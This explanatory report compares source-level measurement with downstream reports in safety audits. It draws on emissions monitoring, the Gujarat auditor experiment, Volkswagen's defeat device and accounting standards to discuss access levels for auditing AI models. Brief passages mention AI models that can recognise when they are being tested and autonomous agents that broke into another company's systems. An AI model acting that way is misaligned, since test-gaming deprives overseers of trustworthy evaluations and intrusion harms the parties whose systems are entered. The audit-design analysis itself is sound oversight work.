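# Measuring at the Source or Relying on Downstream Reports in Safety Audits

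## What does it mean to measure at the source?

A safety audit is an organised check on whether a plant, product or company is as safe as its operators claim or as a standard requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, divides this work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which examines the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Both require evidence, which an auditor can usually get from more than one place. She can measure a hazard where it arises, which is a source-level measurement. She can take a downstream sample, which is a reading from later in the process, after mixing, filtering or selection. Or she can read a secondhand report, which is a statement about a measurement made by someone else, often the auditee (the organisation whose system or claims she is auditing).

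### From the furnace to the quarterly report

A factory chimney illustrates the choice. A furnace burns fuel and produces nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. A control device removes some of them from the gas. The rest goes up the stack and into the neighbourhood air, where it mixes with exhaust from cars and other plants. At the end of the quarter, the company works out its figures and writes a report.

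The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distinguishes two kinds of monitoring in *Basic Information about Air Emissions Monitoring*. Ambient monitoring samples the surrounding air to determine whether a region meets national air quality standards. Stationary source monitoring collects data at a plant to determine whether it meets the rules that apply to it. For example, a continuous monitor in the stack can measure the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the gas as it leaves. A monitor down the road measures the plant's emissions mixed with those from other sources, so its readings, high or low, do not show whether the plant is complying.

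Even at the stack, measuring "at the source" may not mean measuring the pollutant itself. EPA accepts surrogates, so a monitor may read carbon monoxide in place of volatile organic compounds, because carbon monoxide indicates incomplete combustion and so, probably, unburnt compounds. Other instruments read only a temperature or a pressure that affects emissions. The probe's position relative to the control device also matters. Gas measured before the device shows what the furnace produces, while gas measured after it shows what reaches the town. EPA describes measuring both to work out how efficiently the device captures pollutants.

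The final report adds another step, because someone has to turn many readings into one figure. Suppose a stack emits 50 units a day for 29 days and 500 on the thirtieth. The 30-day average is 65. If the rule limits the 30-day average to 100, the plant has complied, and the average is the right number to report. But that average is almost useless for determining whether anyone downwind breathed something dangerous on the thirtieth day.

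### From training data to the system card

The corresponding chain for an AI model starts with data. Developers use deep learning to build general-purpose AI models, the kind that can write text, produce images or operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning as using large amounts of computation to help a model learn complex relationships from very large datasets. Training produces the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose weights anyone can download, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises parts of its input.

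When a user sends a prompt, a computer runs it through the weights in a series of layers. The intermediate numbers are the activations, and the final result, such as a paragraph or a command to another program, is the output. The developer tests a selection of outputs and publishes the results. So the chain runs from training data to weights, activations, outputs and the published report. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes the weights and restarts the chain from that point.

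Most people use "model" and "system" interchangeably, and for an audit this causes real trouble. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two ambiguous in many of them. Their own proposal is that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture (the specification of how a computer applies those parameters). A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. On this definition:

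- Weights belong to the model. So does an adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that some fine-tuning methods attach to a frozen base model.
- The system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives alongside the user's input, belongs to the system, as does any database from which the system retrieves documents.
- Filters that screen inputs or outputs are system components, though a filter that somebody trained may itself contain a model.
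- Activations belong to neither, because they exist only while the computation runs.
- Training data falls within the scope of the model, since it shapes the weights.

An auditor can inspect activations after the fact only if someone recorded them. Otherwise, the auditor has to run the model or get the developer to run it.

Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act makes the same distinction, stating that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Companies use the terms less strictly in their documents. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. The title of such a document therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the developer tested.

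An output filter sits roughly where the control device sits in a chimney. Testing the finished product measures what gets past the filter, while testing the model alone measures what the filter has to catch. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework for benchmarking AI, favours testing the whole system because results for a model alone would not represent how it performs with tools and instructions. It also concedes that tools can make the results harder to interpret. The chimney comparison is imperfect because a running furnace produces emissions whether or not anyone tests it, whereas a model produces outputs only for the inputs that somebody has thought to try.

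### Place and control

Where in the process someone takes a measurement is a separate question from who controls it, meaning who chooses the time, place and instrument, and who holds the raw readings. A test can be direct or independent without being both, though people often treat "direct testing" and "independent testing" as the same thing.

| | Auditor controls the measurement | Auditee controls the measurement |
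|---|---|---|
| **At the source** | An inspector puts her own probe in the stack on a day she picks | The plant runs its own continuous monitor in the stack |
| **Downstream** | A state agency samples the air in the neighbourhood | The plant samples the air at its fence on days it picks |

A secondhand report can describe a measurement from any of these cells. When a company reports its own stack readings, for example, the measurement was taken at the source, but the reader has only the company's description of it.

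Much of US air monitoring falls into two of the four cells. EPA and the state and local agencies run the ambient network, while the plants must do much of the monitoring at the stack themselves, so the party with the better view also has a stake in the result. The same arrangement exists in AI. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams may see a model's internals and its training pipeline, while outside researchers can often observe only the behaviour of the deployed product. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that companies' statements rest on insider access but lack the credibility of a disinterested party, while disinterested parties often lack the access to assess the risk.

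*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the institutional version of this trade-off. A company can be audited by a small group of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access to its internal systems, or by a larger body of third-party auditors with more independence and less access. Working inside a company does not by itself give an auditor control, as the paper's example shows. After autonomous agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers were physically about as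 close to the source as an outsider gets, but their control over what they could measure and publish was much weaker.

### The claim decides what counts as the source

What counts as the source depends on the claim. The stack is the source for a claim about the plant's emissions, but if the claim is that a city's air meets the national standard, the source-level measurement comes from the ambient monitor. Stack readings from every factory in the city would only support an estimate of the city's air quality.

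In AI audits, too, the source depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help with a certain kind of attack, the source is the model. If the claim is that customers cannot get such help from the product, the source is the whole system, including its filters. If the claim is that the training data contained no private medical records, the source is the dataset. If the claim is that a safety committee approved the release after reading the test results, the source is the decision record, which includes the minutes, the sign-off, and the version of the results the committee saw. An auditor could not verify this last claim by examining the model's activations.

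*Frontier AI Auditing* locates risk in the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. It uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. An auditor who tests a model thoroughly and then vouches for the company's release process has made this error, even if she tested the model at the source. The error is easy to make when the interesting technical work is all on the model.

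### How accountants rank evidence

Financial auditors have had to write down which evidence they prefer. In the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of listed companies, does so in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. The current text makes reliability depend on the nature and source of the evidence and on the circumstances in which the auditor obtains it. It then gives some comparisons that hold "in general":

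- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal company sources alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she obtains indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than photocopies or converted electronic versions, whose reliability depends on the controls over conversion and maintenance.
- Information from the company is more reliable when the company's controls over that information are effective.

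The qualifications matter as much as the ranking. An independent source has to be knowledgeable to be preferred. If a third party attaches restrictions or disclaimers to its evidence, the auditor has to weigh their effect. When she uses the company's own figures, she has to test either their accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Watching a procedure gives evidence only about that moment, and the people involved may behave differently because she is watching. She also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

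The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, lists amendments that put more emphasis on controls over information technology and set out what auditors must do with outside documents that they receive electronically through the company. Under the current text, an auditor who receives a customer's purchase order this way, for example, must find out where the company got it and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test either the document for changes or the controls that should prevent them. The PCAOB applies the amendments to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

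"Direct" in this ranking refers to who obtains the evidence. An auditor who samples neighbourhood air with her own instrument has direct evidence in the accountants' sense, even if she is far from the furnace. AS 1105 comes closest to a rule about place in its separate requirement of relevance, which depends partly on whether a procedure tests the claim itself, on its timing and on the level of detail. According to PCAOB staff guidance quoted in CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company’s performance supported*, the more relevant information may not be the most reliable, and vice versa. The standard has no formula for such cases. If evidence from two sources disagrees, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the matter.

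### Four kinds of access to an AI model

How far up the AI chain an auditor can measure depends on what the developer lets her touch. The usual vocabulary for this comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who took three terms from software testing and added a fourth:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, and nothing else.
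- **Grey-box access:** she also sees some internal quantities, such as the probabilities from which the model's next word is drawn, or selected activations.
- **White-box access:** she can inspect and alter the weights and activations. She can also fine-tune the model and compute gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output.
- **Outside-the-box access:** she can see how the developer built and deployed the model, through training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Interviews with staff and governance records, which *Frontier AI Auditing* also asks for, fit here too.

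The first three kinds of access form a scale, which Goyal and colleagues divide into numbered levels. Level 0 is the output alone, level 1 adds the model's raw scores, level 2 adds the activations of the last layer before the output, and so on back to the first layer. Outside-the-box access is not on this scale. Auditors need documents to check the training data, even if they have the weights, and they need access to the model to run any tests. Checking a claim about a release decision requires outside-the-box access and possibly nothing else.

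Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor works through an intermediary and can run any analysis on the model that full white-box access allows, but cannot copy its weights. This restriction matters in negotiations because theft of the weights is one of the things developers fear.

Other writers use the same words differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but cannot see the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would class this as outside-the-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines three levels of access, and each higher level gives deeper access to the model and more information about it. Readers can't tell what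 "grey-box access" means in an audit report unless the report lists what the auditor saw.

Papers also disagree about how much access an audit needs, though less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, which documents alone do not. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, which is compatible with its being the minimum. A black-box auditor who writes her own prompts and keeps her own records may have more control over her measurements than a white-box auditor whose host chooses the model version, the tools and the hours.

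## Why do reports and downstream readings mislead auditors?

A downstream sample or secondhand report can be accurate and still mislead an auditor. Cleaner material can dilute the hazard before anyone samples it. People may then average the readings or pass on only some of them, and time passes before the auditor sees them. The person writing the report may also want a particular answer. Most of these problems can occur even when everyone is honest.

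### Dilution

Suppose a factory discharges 1 cubic metre of wastewater a second into a river, and each litre contains 10 milligrams of a toxic compound. Upstream, the river carries 99 cubic metres a second of clean water. Once the two have mixed, the concentration is

$$\frac{(1 \times 10) + (99 \times 0)}{1 + 99} = 0.1 \text{ mg/L}$$

If the auditor's instrument can't detect anything below 0.2 mg/L, she will record "not detected" for the river. This is correct, but any discharge below 20 mg/L would give the same result, so she has learned very little about the factory. At the pipe, the same instrument would read 10 mg/L, fifty times its detection limit.

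A more sensitive instrument is of limited help. To estimate the concentration at the pipe, she has to multiply her river reading by 100, which multiplies her errors too, so an error of 0.05 mg/L in the river becomes 5 mg/L at the pipe. She also has to know the river's flow that day. If a drought cuts the upstream flow to 9 cubic metres a second, the same discharge produces a reading of 1 mg/L, and the factory appears to be polluting ten times as much.

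The air monitor down the road from the chimney has the same weakness, because it reads a mixture too.

### Averaging

Averages hide short episodes, like the single day at 500 units behind the stack's 30-day figure of 65. How much they hide depends on which average the rule asks for. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, lists the limits that EPA applied to airborne particles between 2001 and 2013:

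- The three-year average of daily fine-particle levels had to stay below 15 micrograms per cubic metre.
- The three-year average of each year's 98th percentile had to stay below 35. The 98th percentile is the level that only the worst 2% of days exceed, or about seven days a year.
- The maximum level of coarse particles had to stay below 150.

A county with 98th percentiles of 50, 25 and 25 in successive years would average 33.3 and meet the 98th-percentile limit of 35, although the first year was far above it. A rule like this is defensible because one smoky week is weak evidence of what people breathe over a decade. A limit on the maximum catches some of what the averages miss, which is presumably why the rules contained both.

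An auditor can't work out the individual readings from their average. If all she has is 33.3, she can't recover the 50 or tell a steady plant from an erratic one. She needs the individual readings, or at least the highest one and how many exceeded the limit.

### Selection

Suppose a plant exceeds its limit half the time. If it takes three independent samples and files only the lowest, it will report an exceedance one time in eight. Every number it files is genuine, so an auditor who checks the filings against the laboratory's paperwork will find nothing wrong.

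Missing readings are even harder to notice. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for local governments that skip air monitoring when they expect bad air, by comparing when monitors were off with the days the same authorities issued pollution alerts. At one monitor in Jersey City, they found that the sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. The practice doesn't look universal, but averaging the recorded data in those areas would make the air seem cleaner than it was.

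Regulators can remove the reward for missing data. In an interview with Resources, Zou described a rule from the Acid Rain Program, EPA's trading scheme for sulphur dioxide from power plants. If a plant's data availability falls below a certain standard, EPA fills the gaps with the highest reading from the preceding days or week. A plant that switches off its monitor on a bad day can therefore be assigned a worse reading than the true one. Zou said that data compliance in the programme is very high.

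### Delay

A report describes the plant as it was when someone took the reading. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, auditors visit high-polluting plants in three seasons and file one report by 15 February the next year. The regulator may therefore be reading about a filter that worked during a visit last spring but failed a week later.

Averaging makes the delay worse. If a plant's emissions doubled six months ago, its three-year average has risen by only about 17%, because those six months make up a sixth of the period. Likewise, a plant that has fixed its problem continues to look bad for years.

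### The reporter's incentives

The people who produce the figures are often penalized when those figures are unfavorable. When EPA finds that a county violates the air standards, the county's factories face stricter permits, and the state and local governments can lose federal approval for highway projects. Local governments also help run the monitors. A company that hires its own auditor can protect itself more simply, by choosing a lenient one. Auditors know this, and a reputation for leniency brings them work.

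Incentives also affect the other mechanisms. Someone has to choose the averaging period, the samples to file and the filing date, and a person with a stake in the result can make a defensible choice each time and still produce a misleading report.

### What is a favourable report worth?

A favourable report is useful only to the extent that safe plants get one more often than unsafe plants do. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 20% of plants are unsafe, and an auditor can either read reports or measure directly. Both methods pass 95% of safe plants. Reports also pass 80% of unsafe plants, while direct measurement passes 10% of them. For 1,000 plants, this gives:

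| | Reports | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plants that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe plants that pass | 160 | 20 |
| **Chance that a passed plant is unsafe** | **17.4%** | **2.6%** |
| Safe plants that fail | 40 | 40 |
| Unsafe plants that fail | 40 | 180 |
| **Chance that a failed plant is unsafe** | **50%** | **82%** |

Before reading a report, the auditor should put the chance that a given plant is unsafe at 20%. A good report lowers that chance only to 17.4%. If reports passed 95% of unsafe plants, the same rate as for safe ones, a good report would leave the chance at 20%, however detailed the report was.

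In this example, an unfavourable report raises the chance that a plant is unsafe from 20% to 50%, because few safe plants get one. An auditor can therefore reasonably take a company's unfavourable reports seriously even while discounting its favourable ones.

Collecting more reports doesn't help much either. A second favourable report would lower the 17.4% to 15.1%, and only if its errors were independent of the first's. If both reports were based on the same company spreadsheet, the second would add nothing.

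### The Gujarat experiment

The 80% in that example is invented, but an experiment in Gujarat measured something close to it. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how plants got their auditors, then checked what the auditors reported.

Under the existing system, dating from 1996, a plant with high pollution potential hired and paid a private firm to audit it every year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But plants that disclosed a payment reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some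 auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

The sample was all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small margin.
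- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew the odds, but these "backchecks" came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

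Late in the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so they could compare the reported readings with repeat readings in both groups.

Under the old system, the reports were very unreliable. For particulates from boiler stacks, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that range. Day-to-day variation can't explain the difference, since it would push readings in both directions and wouldn't cluster them just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

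We can repeat the calculation above with the real particulate figures. Auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants and failed 7, but if the backchecks are correct, about 59 were over the limit. Even if all 7 failed plants were among those 59, about 52 of the 93 that passed were also over the limit, or 56%. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. For particulates, 39% of audit readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported differently depending on who had assigned and paid them, so better auditors joining the new system can't account for the improvement.

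Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution and the change in the share of readings within the limits were both small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which could cut their pollution a great deal and still be over the limit. They also had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator used its most severe penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

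The average depends somewhat on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued against the cap because other samples from the same plants were also very high.

The researchers randomly assigned plants to the two systems, which supports a causal claim about the new system as a whole. Every plant under that system got central payment, assigned auditors, higher fees and backchecks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and thought some would fail alone. Without checks, for instance, auditors might simply take the higher fees without auditing any better.

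There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the backchecks. After allowing for the trend, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that January. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at an old-system plant also reported more accurately at such plants, which is tentative evidence that the backchecks themselves improved accuracy. The experiment doesn't prove that auditees shouldn't pay their auditors.

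Selection also remained a problem, because around 30% of eligible plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. An auditor who studied only the filed reports would have missed them, so the final survey covered plants whether or not they had filed.

### When the auditee knows the schedule

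The 2.6% in the earlier illustration holds only if an unsafe plant looks the same on the day of the measurement as on any other day. Suppose instead that half of the unsafe plants know when the auditor is coming and clean up for the visit, so that they pass as often as safe plants do. Direct measurement then passes 52.5% of unsafe plants, and the chance that a passed plant is unsafe rises from 2.6% to 12.1%. If all of the unsafe plants clean up, that chance rises to 20%, and the auditor learns nothing from the measurement, even with an excellent instrument in the right place.

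Even in Gujarat, only the backchecks were unannounced. Plants under both systems knew their audit dates in advance and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days.

Zou's study shows the effect of a known monitoring schedule on a national scale. Many US particulate monitors run only one day in six, because each sample needs field and laboratory work. EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. EPA publishes the monitoring calendar before the year begins, so anyone can look up which days the monitors will run.

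To see what happened on the other five days, Zou used NASA satellite data from 2001 to 2013 for the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites. The satellite also passes over on unmonitored days, but in most ways it is a worse instrument than the monitors. It estimates particles from their effect on sunlight through the whole depth of the atmosphere, in squares 10 kilometres across, once a day at about 10:30 a.m.

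Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, a small gap that is roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when the county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the value of the annual standard, so the monitor readings were least representative when they mattered most for compliance.

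Several comparisons make it hard to blame the weather or chance. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, nor around monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured hazardous pollutants with no regulatory limit. When a monitor that ran one day in six closed, the gap around it disappeared. Pollution rose on the days it had monitored and changed little on the others, which suggests that people had been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

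It is less clear who was doing this. Factories don't usually have last month's monitoring results to hand, but local governments do. Zou found that on monitored days, local governments were 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and use less energy. But this accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't be the main explanation. Counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing were more likely to have large gaps, possibly because those plants usually run well below capacity and can shift production around.

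A random schedule is the obvious remedy, but Zou doubted that it would be easy, because filter-based sampling needs planning and local polluters may get the dates if local governments have them in advance. Monitoring more often looked more promising. At sites monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou still found a response at those far from any daily monitor.

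### Volkswagen and the known test

Keeping the date secret doesn't help if the auditee can recognise the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. According to slides by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the ICCT wanted to use cars sold in America to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits on nitrogen oxides, and was not looking for fraud.

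For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third was at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

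Both Volkswagens had also passed the standard certification cycle on rollers in a California Air Resources Board (CARB) laboratory. One of them averaged 0.016 grams per kilometre in the laboratory and 0.26 on a long highway drive between California and Washington State, sixteen times as much. The laboratory figure should have been the higher one, because the certification cycle includes a cold start, which normally increases emissions, whereas the road tests began with a warm engine.

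Even a direct measurement can mislead auditors if the system being tested can recognise the test, as some AI models can. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes car software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted. The test measured the car's own exhaust at a regulator's facility, but it followed a standard procedure that the software could recognise. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 vehicles with such software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

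The road tests alone couldn't establish any of this. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had driven, and a gap between laboratory and road results can have innocent explanations. ICCT later listed engine calibration, equipment failure, poor maintenance and weak test procedures as possible causes, alongside deliberate cheating. Testing under unexpected conditions revealed a discrepancy, but investigators still needed the company to explain it.

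The tests finished in May 2013, and the report came out in May 2014. According to CAFEE's timeline, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but its engineers did not admit to CARB that they had used a "defeat device" until 3 September 2015. Later that month, EPA announced that it would add screening for such devices to its compliance checks.

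## How is source-level testing done in plants and company accounts?

People who inspect chimneys, nuclear stores, food factories and company accounts have dealt with misleading readings for decades. Their procedures are elaborate, usually because simpler ones produced wrong results.

### Testing a stack

A stack test measures how much of a pollutant a plant emits or how well its control device works (EPA, *Clean Air Act National Stack Testing Guidance*, 2009). For particles such as soot and dust, the tester uses five numbered methods.

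She first has to decide where to put the probe, because gas doesn't flow evenly up a stack. A bend can throw heavier particles to one side. Under EPA's *Method 1* (2023), she samples at least eight stack diameters after the last bend or other disturbance and at least two before the next. In a stack 2 metres wide, that means 16 metres of straight pipe below her and 4 above. If the stack has no such place, she can work closer to the bend but may have to sample at more points.

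She then divides the cross-section into equal areas, at least 12 in a stack this wide, and samples one point in each. The points lie along two perpendicular diameters, one of them in line with the bend, where the concentration probably varies most. They are closer together near the wall, because a ring there covers more area than one of the same width near the centre. In the 2-metre stack they are 9, 29 and 59 centimetres from the wall at each end of both diameters. She also checks whether the gas is swirling. If the flow is more than 20 degrees off straight on average, she can't use the standard method there.

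The distance rule is only a rule of thumb. In *Single-Point Representative Sampling with Shrouded Probes*, a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, McFarland and Rodgers (1993) point out that a contaminant released at the centre of a long straight pipe may need 50 pipe diameters to spread across it, while four may be enough after a double bend.

Next comes the speed of the gas. EPA's *Method 2* (2016) uses a pitot tube, which has one opening facing into the flow and another facing away. The difference in pressure between them, $\Delta p$, gives the speed:

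$$v = C\sqrt{\frac{2\,\Delta p}{\rho}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the gas, which depends partly on its molecular weight (Method 3) and moisture (Method 4). $C$ is a calibration factor, typically 0.84 for this kind of tube. If $\Delta p$ is 61 pascals and the density is 0.83 kilograms per cubic metre, the gas is moving at 10.2 metres a second. The 2-metre stack has an area of 3.14 square metres, so the flow is 32 cubic metres a second. EPA wants testers to measure the stack themselves where possible instead of relying on blueprints. If this stack were really 1.9 metres wide, using the blueprint's 2 metres would overstate the flow by 11%.

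### Why the nozzle has to match the gas

To collect particles, the tester points a nozzle into the flow and pumps gas through a filter. EPA's *Method 5* (2020) requires "isokinetic" sampling, which means that gas enters the nozzle at the same speed as it travels up the stack. This matters because particles have more inertia than gas and don't turn as easily:

- If the nozzle draws too slowly, some of the gas in front of it flows around it, but the heavier particles carry straight on into the nozzle. The reading is too high.
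- If the nozzle draws too fast, it pulls in extra gas from the sides, and the heavier particles in that gas miss the turn. The reading is too low.

How large the error is depends on the particles' size and density, the nozzle's width, the two speeds, and the density and viscosity of the gas, according to *Estimates of errors in anisokinetic sampling of particulate matter*. McFarland and Rodgers give a formula for the ratio of the concentration entering the nozzle to the true one:

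$$A = 1 + (R-1)\,\frac{1.05\,S}{1+1.05\,S}$$

$R$ is the gas speed in the stack divided by the speed at the nozzle. The Stokes number, $S$, is close to zero for tiny particles that follow the gas and large for heavy ones that don't. The fraction therefore lies between 0 and 1, which puts $A$ between 1 and $R$.

EPA accepts a run if the nozzle speed was between 90% and 110% of the stack speed. $R$ is then between 0.91 and 1.11, so a mismatch in speed can make the reading at most about 9% too low or 11% too high. Lay (1988), in *Nozzle Orifice for Setting Isokinetic Rates*, reported that one device for setting the pump produced rates as high as 145% of the correct rate. At that rate, $R$ is 0.69 and the reading could be up to 31% too low, an error in the plant's favor.

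EPA may accept a run outside the 90–110% range if the result is low compared with the legal limit. This is safe if the nozzle ran slow, because the true figure should be even lower. If it ran fast, the result has to be far enough below the limit that correcting for the error would still leave it under.

Particles can stick to the inside of the probe even when the speeds match. McFarland and Rodgers describe wind-tunnel tests, run at matched speeds, in which a probe design used at nuclear sites lost roughly 60% to 80% of 10-micrometre particles this way. To account for these particles, a Method 5 tester brushes out the probe, rinses it with acetone and weighs what comes off. A probe that runs all year can't be cleaned out for every reading, so McFarland and Rodgers recommended a shrouded design instead for continuous sampling.

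### From a filter to kilograms an hour

The laboratory dries the filter and weighs it before and after the test to the nearest 0.1 milligram. Suppose the filter and the rinse contain 50 milligrams of particles, from 1 cubic metre of gas. By convention, that cubic metre is dry gas at 20°C and normal atmospheric pressure, so the tester has to convert the flow up the stack to the same basis. If the 32 cubic metres a second are at 150°C and normal pressure and contain 10% water vapour, the dry flow at 20°C is

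$$32 \times \frac{293}{423} \times 0.9 \approx 20 \text{ m}^3/\text{s}$$

where 293 and 423 are the two temperatures in kelvin. The emission rate is then

$$50 \text{ mg/m}^3 \times 20 \text{ m}^3/\text{s} = 1{,}000 \text{ mg/s} = 3.6 \text{ kg/h}$$

If she forgot the conversion, she would report 5.8 kilograms an hour.

EPA also requires a leak check after each run, because a leak behind the nozzle lets in outside air, which adds volume but few particles and so lowers the measured concentration. If the gas meter's calibration has changed by more than 5% over the tests, the tester must either discard the tests or use whichever calibration gives the smaller volume of gas. The smaller volume gives a higher concentration, which is the less favorable result for the plant.

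### Checking the monitors that run all year

A stack test usually consists of three runs and takes a few hours. Continuous monitors cover the rest of the year, but the plant owns and maintains them, so regulators require regular checks against a stack test.

For US power plants, a tester takes at least nine readings with the reference method while the monitor is running. Suppose the reference readings average 100 parts per million and the monitor's average 95. The mean difference is 5, and suppose its margin of error at 95% confidence is 3. The "relative accuracy" adds the two and divides by the reference average:

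$$\frac{5 + 3}{100} = 8\%$$

The usual limit for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides is 10%, so this monitor passes. But it fails a separate test for bias, because the difference of 5 is larger than the margin of 3, which means it probably reads low. The plant then has to multiply its later readings by $1 + 5/95$, or about 1.05. If a monitor reads high, the plant can't adjust its readings down.

A monitor can disagree with the reference readings without being faulty. The reference readings come from at least three points across the stack, while the monitor may sample only one. If the gas hasn't mixed, either set of points can be unrepresentative, and EPA's *Probe Location and Stratification* (2015) warns that a plant may need to find the cause of the bias before its monitor can pass. Between tests, the plant runs the monitor unsupervised, and satellite data have cast doubt on some plants'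 readings.

### Balancing the books on nuclear material

For nuclear material, the worry is what has left the plant without anyone recording it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert such material to weapons, relies on a balance much like a bank statement. The plant's operator measures the opening stock, adds receipts, subtracts shipments and compares the result with the closing stock. For example:

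$$100 + 40 - 38 - 101 = 1 \text{ kg}$$

According to the records, 102 kilograms should be there, but the operator found 101. The gap may be measurement error, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some. Suppose the standard error of the whole balance is 0.5 kilograms, so the gap is two standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2.3% of the time. That's a good reason to investigate, but the material could be stuck in the pipes or have gone out with the waste.

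A balance near zero doesn't rule out theft either. If the inspector investigates only gaps of 1 kilogram or more, a thief who takes exactly 1 kilogram has a 50% chance of going unnoticed. The chance of detection reaches 95% only when the thief takes about 1.8 kilograms.

This is much harder in large plants. A plant with a hundred times as much material and the same percentage error would have a standard error of 50 kilograms. Its balance would not show a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the IAEA can't rule out a bomb.

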